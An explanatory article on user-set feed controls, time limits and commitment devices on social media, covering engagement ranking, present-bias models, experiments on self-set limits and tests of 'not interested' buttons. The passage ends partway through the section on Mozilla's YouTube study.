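# User-set goals, feed controls and commitment devices as ways to honor what people want on reflection

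## What are user-set controls, and what problem are they meant to solve?

User-set controls are settings that let people tell a platform or device how to treat them, such as a daily time limit, a "not interested" button, a list of topics, or a choice of feed. They respond to the common complaint that people scroll for longer than they meant to and see things they would rather not have seen. Suppose that most nights a user named Ruth gets into bed at eleven, opens a social media app to look at what her friends have posted, and puts the phone down at one in the morning. The next day she is tired and wishes she had stopped at half past eleven.

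That night, the platform recorded two hours of viewing, a few likes and one angry reply to a stranger, but it recorded nothing about the next morning.

### How an engagement-ranked feed works

Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, ordering a feed by the predicted chance that a user will click, watch, like, share or comment. X (formerly Twitter) is the easiest to describe because it has published much of the code behind "For You", its default feed.

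When Ruth opens the app, the software first gathers candidate posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of the code and put the number at some 1,700, drawn partly from accounts she follows and partly from strangers whose posts match a model of her interests. A second model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely Ruth is to do each of a list of things: like it, reply, repost it, open the author's profile, watch the video. The next step turns these estimates into one number. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write it as a weighted sum,

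$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ is how much that action counts. The software sorts the posts by $S$, filters out those that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe (some of this filtering comes before the scoring), and slots in the advertisements.

The probabilities are forecasts, but the weights, as Li and Gao point out, are the company's judgment of what each reaction is worth. In 2023 a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply down to 5.0. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, the model now predicts about sixty things for every post, and each second it predicts Ruth will spend looking adds 0.004 to the score.

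A small example shows what the sum does. The weights are those of August 2026, the probabilities are made up, and the other terms are left out. A botanical garden that Ruth follows posts a photograph. The model gives her a 10% chance of liking it, a 1% chance of replying, and five seconds of looking:

$$0.5 \times 0.10 + 5 \times 0.01 + 0.004 \times 5 = 0.12.$$

Two strangers are having a quarrel. She has a 2% chance of liking the post, a 4% chance of joining in, and will probably read for thirty seconds:

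$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 5 \times 0.04 + 0.004 \times 30 = 0.33.$$

X multiplies the score of posts from accounts Ruth does not follow by 0.75, which lowers the quarrel's score to about 0.25. That is still twice the photograph's score, so she sees the quarrel first. The company could weight the score differently, and in places it does. The same release adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by people Ruth follows who also follow her.

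The model makes its forecasts from Ruth's own history, and the software also uses her recent activity to choose which candidates to fetch. After she spends two hours reading quarrels late at night, the forecasts of how long she will spend on the next quarrel and how likely she is to reply go up, so it ranks higher in her feed. No term in the sum, as described here, measures what she will think of the evening the next morning. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein explains in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and platforms mistakenly take all of it as a desire for more. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, concedes something similar about his own product. In a passage quoted in Goodwin's *Instagram now lets users tell the algorithm what they want*, he wrote that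 the system learns from what people tap, watch and share, "but you don't really get to tell it what you want".

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026) note in *Bonsai* that engagement ranking suits companies that depend on advertising, but can also make an app feel enjoyable and relevant, so Ruth's first twenty minutes may be exactly what she wanted.

The published code may not fully match what runs on her phone. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 code depends on a model, service, list or value that the release does not contain, and they warn that outsiders cannot confirm that the disclosed code is the code in use. The August 2026 release is fuller and includes the weights, but Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X kept back the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a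 post breaks the rules. The general method of making predictions and then adding them up is fairly safe to rely on, but any particular number may change next month.

### Four things one might mean by what Ruth wants

Her revealed preference is what her behavior suggests she wants. On the evidence of the log, that is quarrels, until one in the morning.

Ruth's stated preference is what she says she wants when someone asks. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) follows earlier work in treating such statements as a proxy for what a person would choose after careful consideration. The proxy is imperfect. If someone asks Ruth at twenty to one, with the next video already playing, she will say that she wants ten more minutes. In a survey, she may say that she wants serious news because that answer sounds good. Because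 of this second problem, Kim and colleagues had their interviewees arrange a feed for an invented persona instead of for themselves.

Reflective preference is the thing the proxy is supposed to track: what a person wants when she considers the matter calmly and stands by her answer. Suppose that on Sunday afternoon Ruth thinks it over and settles on half an hour a night, mostly friends and gardens, no quarrels, and that on Wednesday she would still say so. Then that is her reflective preference. Her regret at breakfast is good evidence for it but isn't quite the same thing, since tiredness colors the morning much as the next video colored the night. (One explanation of why the Sunday plan fails at half past eleven is present bias, the extra weight that people give to what happens now.)

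Finally, an inferred preference is a system's estimate of what she wants, based on behavior, surveys or both. It can be close to any of the other three. A system that learns only from taps and viewing time will mostly reproduce her revealed preference, and will score the quarrels as a success.

What Ruth prefers on reflection is also distinct from what is good for her. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose distinctions Kim and colleagues borrow, separates what someone would desire if she were rational and informed from what is in her interest, and both from what is morally right. Ruth might think calmly about her week and conclude that the two hours she spends scrolling through nonsense at midnight are the best part of it. Scrolling would then be her reflective preference, even if her doctor thought it was bad for her.

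### Two responses, and why one of them is procedural

A platform that wants to honor the Sunday Ruth can try to predict what she would say. El Malki and colleagues describe the usual method. The platform asks some users whether a given post was worth their time, trains a model on their answers, and uses it to predict answers for the posts that nobody rated. It then gives weight to those predictions when it ranks posts. Ruth doesn't have to do anything, and she may never know that this happened.

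Alternatively, the platform can let the user say what she wants and then follow her instructions. Kim and colleagues divide other researchers' proposals roughly this way, into controls for users and preferences built into the ranking's objective. Building preferences into the objective means generalizing from a few answers, because nobody can rate every post she sees. Controls require effort from users and some understanding of what a setting will do.

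The difference in principle is clearest when the two methods produce the same result. Suppose two platforms both pause Ruth's feed after thirty minutes, one because a model estimates that she will regret scrolling longer and the other because she set that limit herself. If the model is wrong, she has little evidence to challenge it with, but she can change a limit she set if it turns out to be wrong. If she raises it to three hours, the second platform lets her scroll that long and has no grounds to object.

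User-set controls are procedural in that they settle who decides (Ruth) and how (through a setting whose terms she can know beforehand), but not what is good for her. The platform doesn't have to decide what a well-spent evening is. This is why the approach appeals to people who worry about paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices without her consent and for her own good.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already takes a similar approach. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of their recommendations that is not based on profiling. Users choose which version to see.

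### Four families of control

Time limits and break reminders affect how long Ruth scrolls but not how her feed is ranked. In October 2025 YouTube introduced a daily timer for Shorts, its feed of brief videos, which Ruth would set in advance in the app's settings. When her time runs out, scrolling pauses, but she can resume whenever she likes, and Shorts still appear in other parts of the app (Android Authority, 2025). Tubefilter (2025) calls this a "hard stop" but also says that she can dismiss the prompt. That makes it a soft limit, which she can override with some effort or time. She could not override a hard limit while it was running. Both kinds are commitment devices, arrangements that a person makes now to restrict her later choices or make some of them harder or more expensive.

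Break reminders only interrupt the user and suggest a pause. OneSec, a related tool described by El Malki and colleagues, adds a delay and a breathing prompt before opening apps that the user has identified as a problem. With nearly all of these tools, Ruth makes her choice in advance, but a soft limit requires her to choose again when she is least inclined to stick to her earlier decision. El Malki and colleagues make a different criticism, that time tools are blunt. A timer can limit Ruth to half an hour, but if she spends that time on quarrels, it does nothing to change that.

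"Not interested", "show less", mute and block buttons act on particular posts or accounts, and Ruth uses them while scrolling, after she has already seen something unwanted. In X's ranking, pressing "not interested" works more like a training example than a rule. The Knight First Amendment Institute analyzed the formula Twitter published in 2023 and found that the predicted chance of a "not interested" press had a high weight, so a user could improve her feed by spending a little time teaching the system what she did not want. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August 2026 code keeps this idea. The model predicts how likely Ruth is to reject, mute, block or report a post, and these predictions count against it. If they outweigh everything in the post's favor, the software compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below all posts with a positive balance. Because each predicted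 reaction has a fixed weight in the sum, a post that Ruth is rather likely to dismiss can still have a positive total if she is likely enough to stare at it first.

Topic settings let users adjust which subjects they see. The current example is Your Algorithm, which Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced in December 2025 for Reels, the app's short-video tab. Instagram extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Ruth opens a panel and finds an AI-written summary of the topics the system associates with her. She can ask for more or less of any topic or type in new ones, and each change applies across the whole app. Some recommended posts then carry a label such as "From Running", which she can tap to revise the setting. She therefore makes most of her choices in advance but can also change them while scrolling.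 According to Goodwin, Mosseri says that language models made this possible because they can describe a cluster of posts in plain words, and that controls for people, moods and types of content will follow.

Even when users are asked what they want, software must still infer part of the answer. When Ruth types "less celebrity gossip", it has to infer which posts count as gossip and how many fewer to show. Instagram promises only that recommendations "will adapt", not that the subject will disappear.

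Chosen and self-written feeds give users the most control, because they govern the ranking rule itself. Some platforms offer a choice between feeds they supply, such as X's "Following" tab, which draws on the accounts a user follows. Bluesky, a social network built on open standards, goes further and allows custom feeds, for which a user or third party writes selection and ranking rules that others can adopt. Third-party tools called SkyFeed and Graze let people assemble a feed from keywords, lists of accounts and filters. These tools are powerful, but users have to turn a wish like "more thoughtful posts about gardens" into something close to code.

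Bonsai, the research system that El Malki and colleagues built for Bluesky, takes the sentence itself as input. A language model turns it into a plan, with proposed sources and criteria for what to include or exclude. The system fetches posts from those sources, a model scores them against the criteria, and Ruth decides how much relevance, recency and popularity should count in the final order. She can inspect and edit each stage. Bonsai requires more work from her than any of the other controls, nearly all of it before she starts to scroll.

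Ruth could use all four at once. Whether she would be better off depends first on whether the controls work, so that she stops earlier and sees fewer quarrels. It also depends on whether people use them. Another question is whether the controls avoid paternalism, since the platform still decides which settings exist and what happens to a user who changes none of them. It also has to decide how to respond when Ruth wants to undo at midnight what she asked for on Sunday.

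## Do time limits and other commitment devices reduce the use people regret?

Time limits reduce use among people who agree to try them. In the fullest experiment so far, limits that people chose for themselves cut their time on tempting apps by about a sixth. But roughly half of the time they saved went to other apps, and they felt at most slightly better. To explain why a limit works even when the person who sets it is also the one using the phone, we first need to explain why Ruth's Sunday plan collapses at half past eleven.

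### Present bias, and what a limit does about it

Economists often describe present bias with a formula that they credit to David Laibson, who published it in 1997. At any moment, a person values a course of action at

$$V = u(0) + \beta \sum_{t \ge 1} \delta^t u(t).$$

Here $u(0)$ is what she gets now and $u(t)$ is what she gets $t$ days from now. The factor $\delta$ represents ordinary impatience, which reduces the value of a reward by the same fraction for each further day of delay. The factor $\beta$ reduces the value of everything that isn't happening now. If $\beta$ were 1, a plan that looked right on Sunday would still look right on Wednesday. When $\beta$ is below 1, she can abandon the plan, because $\beta$ reduces the value of Wednesday night's scrolling when she plans on Sunday but not once Wednesday night arrives.

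Suppose Ruth's $\beta$ is 0.5 and her $\delta$ is 1. Late scrolling gives her 10 units of enjoyment at the time, but tiredness makes her 15 units worse off the next day. In the morning, both the enjoyment and the tiredness lie ahead, so she values the scrolling at $0.5 \times (10 - 15) = -2.5$ and wants to skip it. At night, the enjoyment is immediate and only the tiredness lies ahead, so she values it at $10 - 0.5 \times 15 = 2.5$ and scrolls, even though she has learned nothing new since the morning.

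Her response depends on whether she foresees this. A sophisticated person knows her own $\beta$, so at breakfast she expects to scroll tonight and looks for a way to stop herself. A naive person thinks her $\beta$ is 1. She expects to put the phone down at half past eleven because that is plainly the better choice, so she sees no need for a limit on something she doesn't intend to do.

People can also foresee only part of the temptation. If Ruth believes that her $\beta$ is 0.6, she expects tonight's scrolling to tempt her by only $10 - 0.6 \times 15 = 1$, and she may think that a limit which takes 1.5 units of effort to override will hold. The real temptation is 2.5, so she overrides the limit and ends up just as tired as she would have been without it, after also spending the effort to override it.

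If overriding takes effort $h$, the limit fails whenever $h$ is below 2.5. But a larger $h$ isn't always better, because scrolling is worth more on some nights. If an old friend has just had a baby and everyone Ruth knows is posting about it, scrolling might be worth 20. She would have approved of this in the morning, since 20 is more than the 15 she loses by scrolling, and at night she will override any limit with an $h$ below $20 - 7.5 = 12.5$.

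The table shows what happens on each kind of night. The numbers are enjoyment minus tiredness minus effort, all at full value, which is how the options compare in the morning. (Someone could dispute that the morning's sum is the one that should count.)

| Effort to override | Ordinary night | Rare night |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | scrolls, −5 | scrolls, +5 |
| $h = 1$ | overrides, −6 | overrides, +4 |
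| $h = 3$ | stops, 0 | overrides, +2 |
| $h = 8$ | stops, 0 | overrides, −3 |
| Hard limit | stops, 0 | stops, 0 |

With an $h$ of 3, the soft limit stops the scrolling Ruth regrets and lets through the scrolling she values, whereas a hard limit stops both. An $h$ of 8 is worse than either, because on the rare night when she is tempted enough to override the limit, she spends more effort than she would have thought worthwhile. So the $h$ of a good soft limit has to be only a little higher than the strength of ordinary temptation, and nobody, including Ruth, knows the right value in advance.

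### An experiment with limits that were hard to override

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested limits on 1,933 American adults with Android phones between March and July 2020. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not hint that the study was about phones. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an app made for the study, which recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which people find tempting. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these.

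The researchers then randomized two treatments separately, so a person could receive both, either or neither. About a quarter of participants could earn $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This works out to $2.50 for each hour given up. About 60% could set a daily limit on any app, and they were not paid to use this feature.

These limits were stricter than the ones that come with a phone. When time ran out, Phone Dashboard closed the app. A fifth of the group could extend their time immediately, three fifths had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and a fifth could not extend it. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. The next-day rule matters in the present-bias model because at midnight Ruth could relax only tomorrow's limit, and she still judges tomorrow's scrolling as calmly as she did at breakfast.

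Of the people who could set limits, 89% at some point set one that would have restricted their earlier use. In the final three weeks, which began three weeks after the last survey, 78% still had one. Only about 4% used an option to abandon the limits permanently. Over twelve weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on the six apps than people without limits. The effect weakened only slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week, so novelty can't explain much of it.

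Given their earlier habits, the limits participants set would have cut their use by 53 minutes a day across all apps. The actual reduction was less than half of that, mainly because they kept extending their time. About 12 of the 22 minutes reappeared in other apps on the same phone, where people had set fewer limits. Participants also estimated that they used the six apps for about four minutes more a day on other devices, though this estimate is only marginally significant. If Ruth limits Instagram and then reads celebrity gossip on a news site until one in the morning, her Instagram log will show the reduction but not the time she spent on the news site.

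Paying people to use the apps less had a larger effect. During the three paid weeks, people cut their use of the six apps by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, with no detectable shift to other apps. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence that app use is habit-forming, so scrolling less this month makes it easier to scroll less next month.

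The participants were younger, better educated and more often female than American adults in general. Some 3.3 million people saw the advertisements, 26,101 clicked, and about 2,000 reached the treatments. The researchers removed anyone who already used an app to limit phone use (5% of the sample). Just before the treatments began, they also warned everyone that dropping out later would damage the study and offered them a last chance to leave. People who stay after that warning are probably more conscientious than most. The study also took place early in the pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than usual.

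The help participants received may matter even more. The surveys explained how to set a limit, asked people what limits they wanted on each of the six apps, and encouraged them to enter those numbers immediately. At the start, only 23% of participants were moderately or very interested in limiting their apps, and 34% were not interested at all, so many of the 89% cannot have been looking for such a tool. Allcott and colleagues suspect that offering the limits without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. Their estimate is therefore closer to the effect of a good limit set with help than to the effect of a timer that people must find deep in an app's settings and set on their own.

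### How 22 minutes becomes 31 percent

The study's best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate comes from a model that combines the two treatments, and nobody observed limits reducing use by that much.

In the model, a person planning ahead values an hour of scrolling at its ordinary worth. When the hour comes, she acts as if it were worth $\gamma$ more, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the temptation. Allcott and colleagues note that this formula makes similar predictions to the one with $\beta$ and is easier to estimate.

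They find $\gamma$ by comparing the two treatments. Paying $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so it takes roughly $2.68 an hour to bring about a reduction of one full hour. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 of an hour. A charge that had the same effect would be

$$\gamma = 2.68 \times 0.405 \approx \$1.09 \text{ per hour}.$$

The same method also measures naivety. People with neither treatment used the apps for about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, an error of 4%, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. At the same conversion rate, that error is worth about 27 cents an hour. By this estimate, participants failed to foresee about a quarter of the temptation, which makes them much closer to sophisticated than to naive.

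Habit then enlarges the effect. In the model, each period's use adds to a stock of habit, a share $\rho$ of which carries over from one three-week period to the next, and each unit of the stock raises use by $\lambda$. From the way in which the effect of the payments faded, Allcott and colleagues estimate $\rho$ at 0.299 and $\lambda$ at 1.15. If Ruth permanently scrolls one minute a day less, her weaker habit eventually takes away a further $\lambda\rho/(1-\rho) \approx 0.49$ of a minute, that reduction weakens the habit again, and so on. Adding up the whole series turns the 24.3 minutes into

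$$\frac{24.3}{1 - 0.49} \approx 48 \text{ minutes a day},$$

which is 31% of 153.

Half of the 48 minutes, then, is a projection of what would happen if temptation disappeared and people had time to settle into new habits. The researchers point out that if the model is right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as habits weakened, but it shrank a little. They suggest that motivation may have faded enough to cancel the gain, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. Either explanation could be right, but the 22-minute figure deserves more confidence than the 48-minute one until someone runs a longer trial.

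The model also assumes that demand follows a straight line, that habits fade at a constant rate, and that one person's scrolling doesn't affect anyone else's, but these assumptions are less worrying. It further assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which they did not, since people kept extending them. Correcting for that would raise the estimate, and most of the researchers' alternative versions do give higher figures. The percentage refers to phone time on the six apps, including the web browser, so "social media" is a slightly loose name for it.

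People also vary widely around the average. By the 2021 paper's estimate, temptation accounts for less than ten minutes of daily use for 26% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Many people would gain almost nothing from a limit. Ruth, with her hour and a half of unwanted scrolling, is near the high end.

### Delays that ask whether you meant it

The limits on most phones are much weaker. Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing usually let users override a limit immediately, so $h$ is close to zero. TikTok's 60-minute prompt and Instagram's break reminder are also easy to get past. Making people wait can strengthen a soft limit without turning it into a hard one.

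A wait can reduce temptation as well as annoy people. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief that returns to their experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) explain that if temptation fades quickly, people feel less of it when deciding whether to scroll in a few minutes than when deciding whether to scroll now. A wait moves Ruth's scrolling out of the present, so the markdown applies to it again. On an ordinary night she compares 10 and 15 on equal terms, gets $0.5 \times (10 - 15) = -2.5$, and goes to sleep. When the baby has arrived she gets $0.5 \times (20 - 15) = 2.5$, and waits. The delay has this effect even if waiting takes no effort.

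This only works if the wait is long enough that use after it no longer feels immediate, and nobody has yet published how long that is. The 2020 experiment randomized delays of zero to twenty minutes to find out, but in June 2026 the researchers still described that comparison as forthcoming and called the right amount of friction an open question.

Most of the published evidence on delays concerns one sec, the app with the breathing prompt. Its animation lasts six seconds by default. One sec then tells users how often they have been opening the chosen app and offers buttons to continue or go back. In a six-week study of 280 people, attempts to open the chosen apps fell by 57%, according to TIME, which reported the result before peer review. The fall came partly from people turning back at the prompt and partly from their reaching for the apps less often. David Grüning's dissertation, *Boosting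 digital agency through a self-nudge app*, adds an online experiment with 500 people in which one sec also reduced use.

It is hard to believe that a six-second wait takes much effort or delays scrolling enough that it stops being an immediate reward. When Grüning and his colleagues tested the parts of the prompt separately, the button that let people turn back had the strongest effect. That would make sense if people often open apps without deciding to. Ruth opens Instagram without thinking while she waits for the kettle, and when the prompt lets her turn back, she does, because she never wanted to use it. Present bias describes people who choose to scroll and later regret it, but the prompt seems to help at least partly with scrolling that people never chose.

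Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, studied the app over a longer period. They analyzed logs from 1,039 existing users, covering 13.4 weeks on average and 1.3 million attempts to open an app. Users abandoned 33% of these attempts. Daily attempts dropped steeply at first and then leveled off.

The share of attempts at which people turned back also fell. Haliburton and colleagues suggest this is because the absent-minded openings are gone and the remaining ones are deliberate, and several users described it that way. But another user said that after a couple of months the wait had become just something you do to get into Instagram, and no longer stopped them as it had at the start. Both explanations are probably true of different people, and a log of taps doesn't show which one applies to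 whom.

The study had no control group, and people tend to install such an app when their scrolling is at its worst, so some would have cut down anyway. The researchers recruited through a banner inside the app, so they missed anyone who had already given up on it. They counted openings rather than minutes, so people may have opened Instagram less often but stayed longer. Frederik Riedel, a co-author, makes the app, and one sec's website describes Grüning as part of its team. The results may still be right, but an independent trial with a comparison group and a record of minutes would be better evidence than another year of logs.

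### People loosen their own rules

Even an effective tool may do little good if people stop using it. The clearest evidence comes from HabitLab, a platform that helps people spend less time online by putting obstacles in their way. In *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021), Kovacs and colleagues analyzed the logs of more than 8,000 users. People typically began with demanding obstacles and chose easier and easier ones over time, but expected to return to the harder ones very soon. Haliburton and colleagues think the results cast doubt on whether such people ever return.

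In the model's terms, these users were sophisticated enough to install HabitLab but naive about whether they would keep it strict. On each visit, they put off the harder obstacle until the next visit, when it would seem just as unwelcome.

Users of one sec show a milder pattern. In the same logs, 280 people, or 27%, had at least one gap of more than two days. They were most likely to start one on a Friday, and their attempts to open apps rose sharply in the hours beforehand, perhaps because they had grown tired of the prompt and switched it off for the weekend. When they came back, their attempts were high again at first but soon fell. The researchers identified breaks only by gaps in the log, so a few of them may be periods when people didn't try to open the apps. If most of these gaps are real breaks, a lapse need not end the tool's benefit, at least for people who return to it.

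Weaker tools seem to lose their effect faster. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested an intervention that used features already built into the iPhone and was designed to be easy to opt out of. Participants' old patterns of use began to return after a few days.

Compared with this, the decline in the 2020 limits experiment looks remarkably small. Part of the reason may be that changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people could not relax it in the moment of temptation, although most could get extra time by waiting. But participants also received $25 for completing the surveys and keeping Phone Dashboard on their phones until the end, an incentive to stay that HabitLab's users did not have.

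A limit may even increase use. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, a post in the newsletter technosapiens, describes a series of experiments in which people did a short task with an app or website, such as browsing Pinterest for up to five minutes. Those who set themselves a time limit generally browsed longer than those with no limit, unless they chose a very low one. In a final experiment, participants assigned to choose a limit of 10 to 40 seconds spent less time than people without one. A likely explanation is that people treat a generous limit as an allowance. If Ruth would have stopped after ten minutes on a quiet night, she could take a half-hour limit to mean that she has twenty minutes left. This is a secondhand account of tasks lasting a few minutes, and people in the 2020 experiment cut their use over months, so the findings are a reason to set limits below one's current use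 rather than to avoid them.

### Do people want to be held to their plans?

People seldom look for ways to restrain themselves, and sellers seldom offer them, though we would expect both if present bias is common and people know they have it. Laibson (2018) called this the commitment puzzle in his Ely Lecture to American economists, *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*. His slides list just three common arrangements whose only purpose is to bind: software that blocks websites, removing a distracting app from an iPad, and, with a question mark, buying a pint of ice cream instead of a gallon. Two of the three concern screens, so if people want commitment anywhere, they probably want it for screen use.

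Laibson's slides connect the puzzle to naivety, since a naive person would never bind herself unless she got something in return. In the model, even a sophisticated person can have reason to refuse a limit. If she cannot easily override it, it will also stop her when she has good reason to exceed it, such as on the night a baby arrives. If such nights are common enough, she is better off without the limit.

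Besides present bias, optimism about how busy they will be later may keep people from following their plans. *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, a 2020 discussion paper, distinguishes the two experimentally by how people respond to information about their own past choices, and rejects the idea that present bias alone explains the failures. An optimist sees no need for a limit because she thinks next week will be easier, so telling her what she did in previous weeks could help her without binding her. Participants in the limits experiment still underestimated their use after such a reminder, but their error was small.

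Those participants did put a monetary value on the limits. After three weeks with them, they made a series of choices between keeping the limits for another three weeks and losing them in exchange for a payment, which ranged from $20 down to slightly below zero. On average, they chose to give up $4.20 to keep the limits; about 58% gave up at least something, and 20% more than $10. However, turning down a researcher's money is easier than spending one's own, and the researchers carried out the choices of only one participant in 500.

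According to Allcott and colleagues, Carrera and colleagues showed in 2021 that people can accept a commitment without perceiving any problem of self-control, either because they think the experimenter would like them to or because they choose carelessly. If so, some of the demand for commitment is a mistake. Allcott and colleagues reply that Carrera and colleagues studied a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, whereas their own participants lived with their limits for twelve weeks. People who used tighter limits also reported more trouble with their phones and more desire to cut down, a pattern that careless choices would not produce. Carrera and colleagues prefer to measure self-control problems by how much people value an offer of payment, and that method implied even larger problems among the participants.

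The second and third replies are strong. The first is weaker than it sounds, because a participant who did nothing presumably kept the limit that a survey had encouraged her to set. Many people probably do want some help keeping to their plans, but 89% is probably well above the share who would seek it out. Naivety doesn't seem to be the main reason for that difference, if participants foresaw three quarters of their temptation. Allcott and colleagues list other possible reasons, including that people haven't heard of the tools or that the tools are too easy to evade.

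### Less use and feeling better

Ruth wanted to be less tired and to stop regretting her evenings. The evidence that time limits and other commitment devices help with this is more mixed than the evidence that they reduce screen time.

By their own accounts, people with limits cut some of the use they regret. They were less likely to say that they used their phones for longer than they intended, lost sleep over them or had trouble putting them down. The gap between the time they spent and the time they would ideally have spent shrank by about five percentage points. They also became slightly more likely to say that their phones made their lives better, while people who received payments did not. Across all the survey measures combined, the benefits of both treatments were two to three times larger among people who had wanted to cut down or had shown more signs of addiction at the start.

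Neither the limits nor the payments improved general well-being much. On an index that covered happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety, depression, concentration, distraction and sleep, limits produced an improvement of 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The payments, which cut use much more, produced 0.09. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction, and neither treatment clearly affected happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Allcott and colleagues point out that leaving Facebook entirely for four weeks, in an earlier experiment, also produced an improvement of only 0.09.

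A trial of an app called Wellspent had similar results. Users set time limits for the social media apps that give them the most trouble, and when the time is up, a full-screen message encourages them to stop. According to *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* (2025), people who received the app spent less time on their most troublesome apps than a control group and reported less problematic phone use overall. They did not report less problematic use of social media in particular, and they felt no more capable of controlling themselves. The trial's main report, *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026), cites an earlier randomized trial of MyTime, an app that showed college students how long they were spending on each app and reminded them of their goals. Those students used their phones less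 and felt more in control. It is therefore unclear whether such tools make people trust themselves more, and it would be rash to assume that people will manage without them.

The effects are modest partly because the last half hour of scrolling is not worth much to people either way. On the 2021 estimates, the final minutes of an evening's scrolling cost people at most $1.09 an hour, and the earlier minutes cost them less. The average loss over the whole 24 minutes is half that rate, or 22 cents a day and $4.62 over three weeks. This is close to the $4.20 that people gave up to keep their limits, which is reassuring because the two methods are quite different. It also means that someone can scroll for much longer than she planned and lose fairly little on a typical day. The researchers could not estimate how the loss adds up over years. After a long period of scrolling less, people might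 find more peace of mind, or they might miss their friends.

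## Do "not interested" buttons and topic settings change what people see?

Ruth needs controls over the feed itself to change what she sees before her time limit runs out. Researchers who repeatedly pressed "not interested" buttons on a single topic removed most of that topic from the feed, but YouTube volunteers who pressed them only occasionally saw a much smaller change. No outside researcher seems to have published a test of topic settings such as Instagram's Your Algorithm.

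### What a press does

The simplest buttons remove one post. Instagram calls this "Hide", and Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a description of the ranking updated in June 2026, says that Ruth will never see a hidden post again. Other buttons block a source, as YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" is supposed to do. Hiding and blocking are rules, and Ruth can check whether the platform follows them.

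Other buttons change the data the ranking model uses. Pressing one can count as a sign that Ruth would reject similar posts, which lowers their scores. YouTube also lets her delete a video from her watch history, which presumably stops the model from using it to recommend similar videos.

"Not interested" can do different things on different platforms. On X, as described earlier, pressing it creates a training example. On Instagram, according to Meta, pressing it stops all recommendations from that author, and the system "will attempt to demote similar content". If Ruth presses it on a botanist's one angry post, Instagram will also stop recommending his posts about orchids.

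Whether she notices a demotion depends on what else is in the score. Suppose that a platform gives a post 0.01 points for every second it expects Ruth to watch, and subtracts 2 points multiplied by the chance that she will press "not interested". Suppose also that it makes both forecasts by simply looking up her record. (The numbers are invented, and real models use far more information.) Ruth has seen fifty quarrels, watched them for an average of thirty seconds, and pressed the button on one. The next quarrel scores

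$$0.01 \times 30 - 2 \times \frac{1}{50} = 0.26.$$

A photograph from the botanical garden, which she would look at for five seconds and has never rejected, scores 0.05. Pressing "not interested" once lowered the quarrel's score by 0.04, but it still ranks well above the photograph. She would have to reject seven of the fifty quarrels for the score to fall below the photograph's, to 0.02. If she then watched fifty more without rejecting any, her rejection rate would halve to 7%, and the next quarrel would score 0.16 and rank first again.

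The platform could give her press more weight. If the weight had been 20 instead of 2, that single press would have pushed the quarrel's score below zero.

Viewing time also has the advantage that platforms collect it on every video without any effort from the user. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, a 2025 paper on unwanted recommendations, examines data from 27,000 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. The users watched an average of 7,417 short videos each, but only about 29% of users gave negative feedback on any. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, point out that a user can take back a like but cannot "unwatch" a video.

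Most of the predictions that Meta lists for Instagram concern behavior, such as whether Ruth will comment, turn on the sound or open the author's profile. One comes closer to her stated preference by estimating how likely she is to click "Interested" if the app offers her the choice. But the inputs Meta lists for this prediction include her past behavior, such as what she has reshared and which parts of the app she has just visited.

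### A trial with a placebo button

In December 2021 the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser, began testing whether YouTube's buttons did nothing, like some buttons at pedestrian crossings.

Volunteers installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter, which randomly assigned each of them to a group. In all but one group, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every YouTube video. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube a "dislike", a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In a placebo group, pressing it sent nothing.

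Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports 22,722 participants and nearly 568 million recommended videos, but the study's main result is based on fewer people. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that 6,147 participants rejected at least one video. Together they rejected 30,314, or about five each, during a study that lasted almost seven months.

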